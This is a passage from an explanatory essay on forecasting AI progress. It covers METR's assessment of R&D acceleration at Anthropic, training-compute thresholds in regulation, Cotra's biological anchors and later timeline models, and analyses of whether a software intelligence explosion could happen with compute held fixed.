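Research, compute and automation probably all contributed, since Pachocki names all three. Thirteen models are too few to show how much each factor contributed, especially because some of the models, such as GPT-4o and o1, seem to share the same pretraining.

### METR at Anthropic

METR had much better data on Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 12 August to 29 October examining internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It also held about fifteen interviews.

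METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3.

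METR is confident that the speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", but compute may still have contributed as much progress each year as it did before. Suppose that compute and software each used to supply half of the progress, as several estimates suggest. If total progress has doubled and compute's contribution is the same, then software's contribution has tripled. Software that used to improve threefold a year would now improve 27-fold. If software already supplied three quarters of the progress, which is closer to Kaplan's view, the figure would be about 13-fold. In either case, a forecaster who projected Anthropic's progress from its training compute alone would have missed the speed-up.

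METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR finds such reports hard to interpret, but they could be roughly right, because under Amdahl's law, making a little over half the work 12 times as fast would only double the overall speed. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

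Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its high-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

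One rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI and was catching up. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, while Anthropic's had a similar break only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as it originally did. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which gives this explanation some support. METR suggests instead that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

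A larger model could also explain part of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit a jump when Anthropic introduced the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi agrees that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but says the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay's estimate still shows an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's 1.9.

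### Computing power as a legal threshold

Governments have used training compute as a stand-in for capability to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the American threshold.

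In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind identified three issues that had made training compute a weaker proxy for capability. When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model.

A FLOP spent on one kind of training can add far more capability than a FLOP spent on another. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, with reasoning training that used less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. The same extra compute spent on pretraining would have changed the score very little, though part of the gain came from longer thinking at inference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME math competition through reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of its base model's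 pretraining compute. A regulator counting total FLOP would record only a small increase in each case.

Companies also use compute for things that the usual total leaves out. Distilling a small model from a larger one takes compute to train the larger model, generate its outputs and train the small model, but policies typically include only the last of these. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text that GPT-4o generated, and producing that text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The EU act includes compute used to generate synthetic data, but the Biden order did not. Both leave out compute used to train reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning.

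Finally, what a finished model can do depends on its inference budget and tools. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to files, tools and databases, without further training. OpenAI's o3 also performs much better with tools.

If better pretraining algorithms were the only problem, policymakers could update the thresholds from time to time. For example, if they knew that software had become three times as efficient, they could cut the threshold to a third. Epoch AI thinks such updates are probably not enough, because nobody understands well how much capability each newer method adds per FLOP, or how the methods interact.

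Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. Companies allocate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the unit is the same for everyone. Regulators may only need to identify which models deserve a closer look, and the most capable models will probably still come from the companies that spend the most on compute. A threshold can work as a filter even if it can't predict a model's test scores, though Kaplan's disclosure suggests that one set at 10^26 would have missed models at the frontier.

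### Separating compute from better methods

The published figures aren't enough to work out how much of the recent progress came from compute. OpenAI published each model's loss without its training compute, and Kaplan gave an upper bound that covers most but not all of Anthropic's 2026 models. The same fall in loss could have come from more compute, from better data and methods, or from both. All three also improved together, so nobody outside the companies can compare a model that had only more compute with one that had only better data and methods.

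*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes figures that would help answer this question. Suppose a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25, and calculates that the 2025 recipe would need 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The software gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. But some algorithms work better at larger scale, so part of that gain exists only because the company also used more compute.

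To find the gain without that help, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 recipe and 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. Davidson made up these numbers, but he guesses that the two results would be close for real companies, because they probably measure progress every few months, before compute has grown much. He wants companies to publish the data needed to check this.

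## How have forecasts that relied on the equivalence turned out?

Forecasters have rarely had the figures that Davidson wants companies to publish, so they have used assumptions instead. They pick a level of AI and estimate how much compute a developer would need to reach it with current methods. Then they project how much companies will spend on their largest training run, how much calculation a dollar will buy, and how much better software will get. Multiplying the three projections gives the effective compute of the largest run in each future year. The forecast date is the year when that effective compute reaches the estimated requirement.

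Suppose the largest run today uses 10^25 FLOP and the requirement is 10^35, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. Developers would cross it in 10 years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and in 21 years if it grew threefold a year.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec made forecasts by comparing computing power with the number of operations the human brain performs each second. In 1988 he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000, and both predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

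### Three estimates of the requirement

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a mind, whereas Moravec had looked at the compute needed to run one. Her report used "biological anchors", which are guesses at the requirement based on facts about living things. *Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that the main method starts with the amount of calculation the brain does while thinking, then estimates how much training a neural network of that size would need with the methods of the day. This gives an enormous number, which also depends on whether the network must learn to plan over seconds or over years. Another anchor was all the calculation done by animals' brains over the course of evolution.

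Cotra combined the anchors into one weighted range and projected when effective compute would reach it. Her median date was around 2050. She linked compute to capability by assuming that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that better software mostly lowers that amount. She also considered a breakthrough that would make an impossible training run feasible.

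Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, derived its computing requirement from the scaling laws of language models. In its setup, a judge reads a text and has to decide whether an expert or a model wrote it. The better the model predicts expert text, the more the judge has to read before deciding. Epoch AI reasoned that if a judge can't tell the difference over the length of a scientific paper, the model can do the work of writing one, and that automating science would transform the economy.

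The excess loss, meaning the part above the floor, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge. For a model the size of Chinchilla, it is about 0.25. An ideal judge who starts undecided and wants odds of 10 to 1 needs evidence worth ln(10), or 2.3, so about nine tokens are enough. Epoch AI guessed that a human judge would need about 53 times as much text, or roughly 500 tokens here. Its target was centred on about 21,000 tokens, so the excess loss would have to fall by a factor of more than 40. Each halving takes about a hundred times the compute, which puts the requirement between 10^34 and 10^35 FLOP.

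Epoch treated such figures as upper bounds because a developer might find an easier route than imitating experts this closely. It moved them toward 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, by cutting the distance in orders of magnitude to five sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30. This gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch presented the forecast as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as the authors' overall views. The median date is still three years away. The forecast depends most on a formula fitted to internet text holding over about ten more orders of magnitude.

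Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published Tom Davidson's model in 2023. Davidson kept Cotra's range for the AGI requirement and also asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He assumed that the share of tasks AI can do depends on effective compute, so the question became how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate the two levels.

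There was little evidence on how much more computing power AI would need to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises some of it. The brains of more and less able people differ by less than one order of magnitude, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 used about two orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-3, and the difference between those models looks smaller than the difference between doing 20% of jobs and all of them, which suggests a larger gap. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

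Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude at half an order of magnitude a year would take eight years. Davidson's full simulation included a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research on software and chips by taking over part of it, and this cut the time to five years with his best-guess inputs. Across many runs with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. His median date for AGI was 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for Cotra's framework.

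### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Many forecasters now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of it arriving by the middle of that range. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares her model's inputs with what happened. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, which Alexander considers impressive because it meant more or less predicting the data centre boom. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, which added some compute. The large error was in software, where Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year and Epoch later estimated 200%, a threefold annual gain.

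Cotra had based her rate mainly on the AlexNet study of image recognition, which found a 44-fold drop in the compute needed to match AlexNet. That is a halving every 16 months, or a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark like AlexNet's but not at a system nobody had built. She wrote that she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of the model. Even the unadjusted 1.7 would have been far too low. Alexander attributes this to matching AlexNet being an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while frontier models had much more room for improvement.

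Alexander took these figures from John Crox, who had updated Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), but he and Crox disagree about how fast the original forecasts expected effective compute to grow. Alexander gives 3.6-fold a year for Cotra and Davidson, and Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's interactive model. Alexander says the gap to AGI was about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long that gap takes to cross at each rate, ignoring the slowdowns and feedback loops in the full models.

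| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Crox's figure for the original model) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for the forecasts) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch's estimate of real growth) | 12 | 2032 |
| 36-fold (the same growth in hardware, with software improving tenfold a year) | 8 | 2028 |

The last row uses Epoch's 2026 best guess for software progress across all of training. Anyone who replaces Cotra's software rate with a better one still has to choose among the published rates, and that choice moves the date by several years.

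An error in a growth rate usually distorts a forecast far more than an error in an anchor. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critical reply on LessWrong, points out that someone who multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, will typically be wrong by a factor of only about 4.6, because some errors cancel. An error in a rate compounds every year. The gap between 1.3-fold and threefold annual progress in software grows to a factor of about 65 after five years and more than 4,000 after ten.

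Alexander concludes that correcting one or two inputs would have made the forecast valuable and prescient. He says that Crox's recalculation with Epoch's numbers gives AGI in 2030. But Crox also lowered the amount of compute that full automation requires.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
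| Both | late 2028 |

Crox based the lower requirement on what AI could already do. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and estimated that they had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude. Going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

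The 2030 date is the average of Crox's central, aggressive and conservative scenarios. The aggressive scenario put full automation in 2026, which is almost over. Crox admits that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with data, and it moved the date more than Epoch's growth figures did. The 2030 forecast therefore supports Cotra's model less than Alexander suggests, because reaching that date also required cutting the model's original requirement by almost four orders of magnitude.

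### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method in 2021. He saw no reason to think that the amount of computation done by the brain or by evolution had any connection to the compute a future AI would need. He also expected people to find new approaches whose effect nobody could express as a multiplier on compute. Engineers could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and it would be odd to describe that change as more efficient use of the materials of 1900. If current methods would take until the 2050s, Yudkowsky argued, researchers would probably find better ones first. He therefore expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it.

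Alexander thinks the conclusion has held up and the new approach Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared, because progress since 2020 has come from larger training runs and steady improvements to similar methods. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 used only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from letting models think longer. A commenter on the reply answered that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gave roughly two years of progress almost for free but left long-run scaling much the same.

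This dispute is hard to settle because researchers can count reasoning models as a software gain, which makes the progress fit the framework. Alexander credits Cotra because improvements since 2020 have been measurable in effective FLOP, but the definition of effective compute almost guarantees that. The testable claim was Cotra's forecast of how fast effective compute would grow, which turned out to be wrong.

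Yudkowsky's doubts about the anchors look stronger than his argument about new approaches. More than 90% of the calculation in the evolution anchor happened in nematodes, tiny worms. According to the critical reply, an estimate dominated by worms should have made people suspicious of the reasoning behind the other anchors too. Alexander argues in the anchors' defence that the extreme ones cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days, barely changes the result. That shows the evolution anchor had little effect on the result, but it gives no reason to believe the human-brain anchor. Still, Yudkowsky's argument implies only that AGI will come before 2050, and someone planning for the 2030s needs to know how much earlier.

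Others identified the software forecast as the weak input. The blogger nostalgebraist noted that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research guessed that software would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also criticised the model for using single fixed values for chip prices and software progress, which made it overconfident. Using a range for the software rate would have put more weight on early dates.

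### Later forecasts

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. She said most of the changes came from further thought and conversation rather than events in the world. She made about five adjustments, and none of them was simply a faster rate of software progress. The 2020 forecast therefore had several inputs that could reasonably have been set differently, so it is harder to blame its late date on one bad number.

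Her short-range forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 she predicted how far AI would advance that year, and within about two months she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions were "much too conservative". She had forecast performance on tasks directly, without estimating the compute required, so forecasting without compute doesn't remove the tendency to expect too little.

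Other forecasters of benchmark scores did better over a single year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They underestimated the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points. Those forecasts covered one year and Cotra's covered thirty, so comparing their accuracy is weak evidence about which method is better.

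Some later forecasts keep Cotra's effective compute but drop her comparisons with biology. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version of the project's model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that such a system needs, where Cotra had used brains. This ties the requirement to evidence about AI, but the forecast then depends on what a doubling of the time horizon means, which is uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

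### What happens if compute slows down?

All these forecasts have to say something about what happens when companies can no longer increase compute so quickly. Whitfill and colleagues work this out for the time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute E that researchers use for experiments:

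growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^δ

Here k is a constant, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive δ means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. As A rises, the bottom of the fraction grows, so algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if E keeps growing. In the long run, A grows λ/δ times as fast as E. If E stops growing, the rate of improvement falls toward zero.

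Training compute and experimental compute have both grown quickly, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that they stay in proportion. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of C and, after a short delay, the growth of A. The growth of the time horizon also halves, so a time horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training recipe stays nearly the same. On logarithmic axes, the graph of horizon against compute was close to a straight line, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. Adjusting for this raised the explained variation to about 95%. The researchers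 don't consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

They then applied the result to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A time horizon of one month at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend simply continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

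The forecast depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the result simple, and they show in an appendix what changes if researchers' labour also matters. If labour and compute count equally in research, and better algorithms normally supply half of progress, then halving compute growth while labour keeps growing at its old rate slows the horizon's growth to 62.5% of its previous rate. A 7-month doubling time then becomes about 11 months, instead of the 14 months implied by the original assumption. If AI systems do the labour and their output speeds up, the delay could shrink further or disappear.

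METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. This is some evidence against treating capability and compute as the same quantity, though faster growth in experimental compute might explain part of the speed-up.

### Could AI keep improving with compute held constant?

If compute alone drives progress, holding it constant eventually stops progress. But if better software counts as extra compute, and AI can write better software, progress might speed up without new chips. This possibility, called a software intelligence explosion, is a modern form of the "foom" that rwallace argued against in 2010.

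Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates AI systems improving AI software while compute stays fixed. The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Better software gives the company more AI labour, which produces better software, and so on. Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute improves AI as much as it has in recent years, even though all of the growth now comes from software. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold software gain counts as three years of normal progress. Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability is a reason to doubt this, because doing the same tasks with a thousandth of the compute might not bring the new abilities that three years of progress used to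 bring.

Forethought uses r for the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software produces enough extra AI labour to make the next doubling come sooner, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Forethought started from Epoch's estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, and adjusted it several times. It doubled the estimate to 2.8 because better training software also produces more capable AI, and raised it to 4 to include post-training. It then lowered it to 3 because the supply of compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would be working at a fixed scale of hardware, and to 1.2 to allow for discoveries getting harder over the next few years. Several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the middle estimate is weak evidence about whether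 r is above or below 1. Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It also assumed that r falls to zero as software approaches a physical limit, which it placed 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

The simulation gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten. Much of this comes from one input, the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, which Forethought drew from a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. Software supplies half of normal progress in the model, so three years of total progress in one year requires six years of software progress, and ten years requires twenty. Constant speed-ups of 6 and 20 would therefore be enough. The chance of drawing at least 6 is about 60%, and the chance of drawing at least 20 is about 17%. The feedback loop makes some runs faster and others slower, but the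 simulation's overall probabilities would be almost the same without it.

### Can labour replace compute in research?

The size of the initial speed-up depends on how much AI researchers can achieve without additional chips for experiments. Forethought's simple economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour. In interviews, AI researchers gave estimates that imply speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Forethought chose a lower range partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

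Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when the price of labour rises 1% relative to compute, companies use 2% more compute per worker. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other a company has.

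Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies gave each researcher far more of it. When Whitfill and Wu treated total research compute as the input, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour and compute could easily replace each other.

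But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best models, and as those models grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead, their estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

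Forethought's middle values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for δ, with labour and compute counting equally in research. Under these values, Whitfill and Wu's conditions give three different answers.

| Elasticity | Condition for lasting acceleration | With Forethought's values |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than δ | 0.6 against 0.25, so progress accelerates easily |
| Exactly 1 (Forethought's assumption) | half of λ is greater than δ | 0.3 against 0.25, so it only just accelerates |
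| Below 1 | δ is below zero | 0.25, so it does not accelerate |

Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that δ is below zero, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves. A low elasticity would therefore almost rule out a software-only explosion, though AI could still speed up research for a while.

The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent a third as much on research as on training. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which fixes the number of possible frontier experiments, whose effect they were trying to measure. The first estimate has better data, but adding the size of frontier models to the calculation changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if the estimate's model were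 right. Neither number is a good basis for choosing a row of the table.

Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that millions of AI researchers might also be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results. Forethought accounts for this by assuming that having 30 times as many researchers helps much less than having researchers who think 30 times as fast.

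### Which way do scale-dependent methods push?

Some methods become more valuable as developers use more compute, so efficiency improves more slowly when compute is held constant. Using the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient from 2017 to 2025, given the actual growth in compute. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only about 155-fold, most of it from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Holding compute fixed therefore lowers the yearly gain from about 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold and lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13.

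This suggests that software would improve about half as fast if compute stopped growing. Forethought already made almost the same reduction when it lowered r from 3 to 1.7 for a fixed scale of hardware, using the difference between two estimates for image recognition. The evidence from language models supports that reduction, but applying another of the same size would count the effect twice.

Forethought's notes also include an argument for faster progress. If each new scale of compute makes a different set of methods useful, companies that have just reached a much larger scale will have explored few of the methods that work there. If developers increased their largest training runs from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP before handing research over to AI, the AI researchers would have many improvements left to find, even without more chips.

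On this view, the slow progress measured at 10^18 FLOP is a poor guide to progress during a pause at 10^32 FLOP, because thousands of researchers have spent years searching for improvements at the smaller scale and nobody has reached the larger one.
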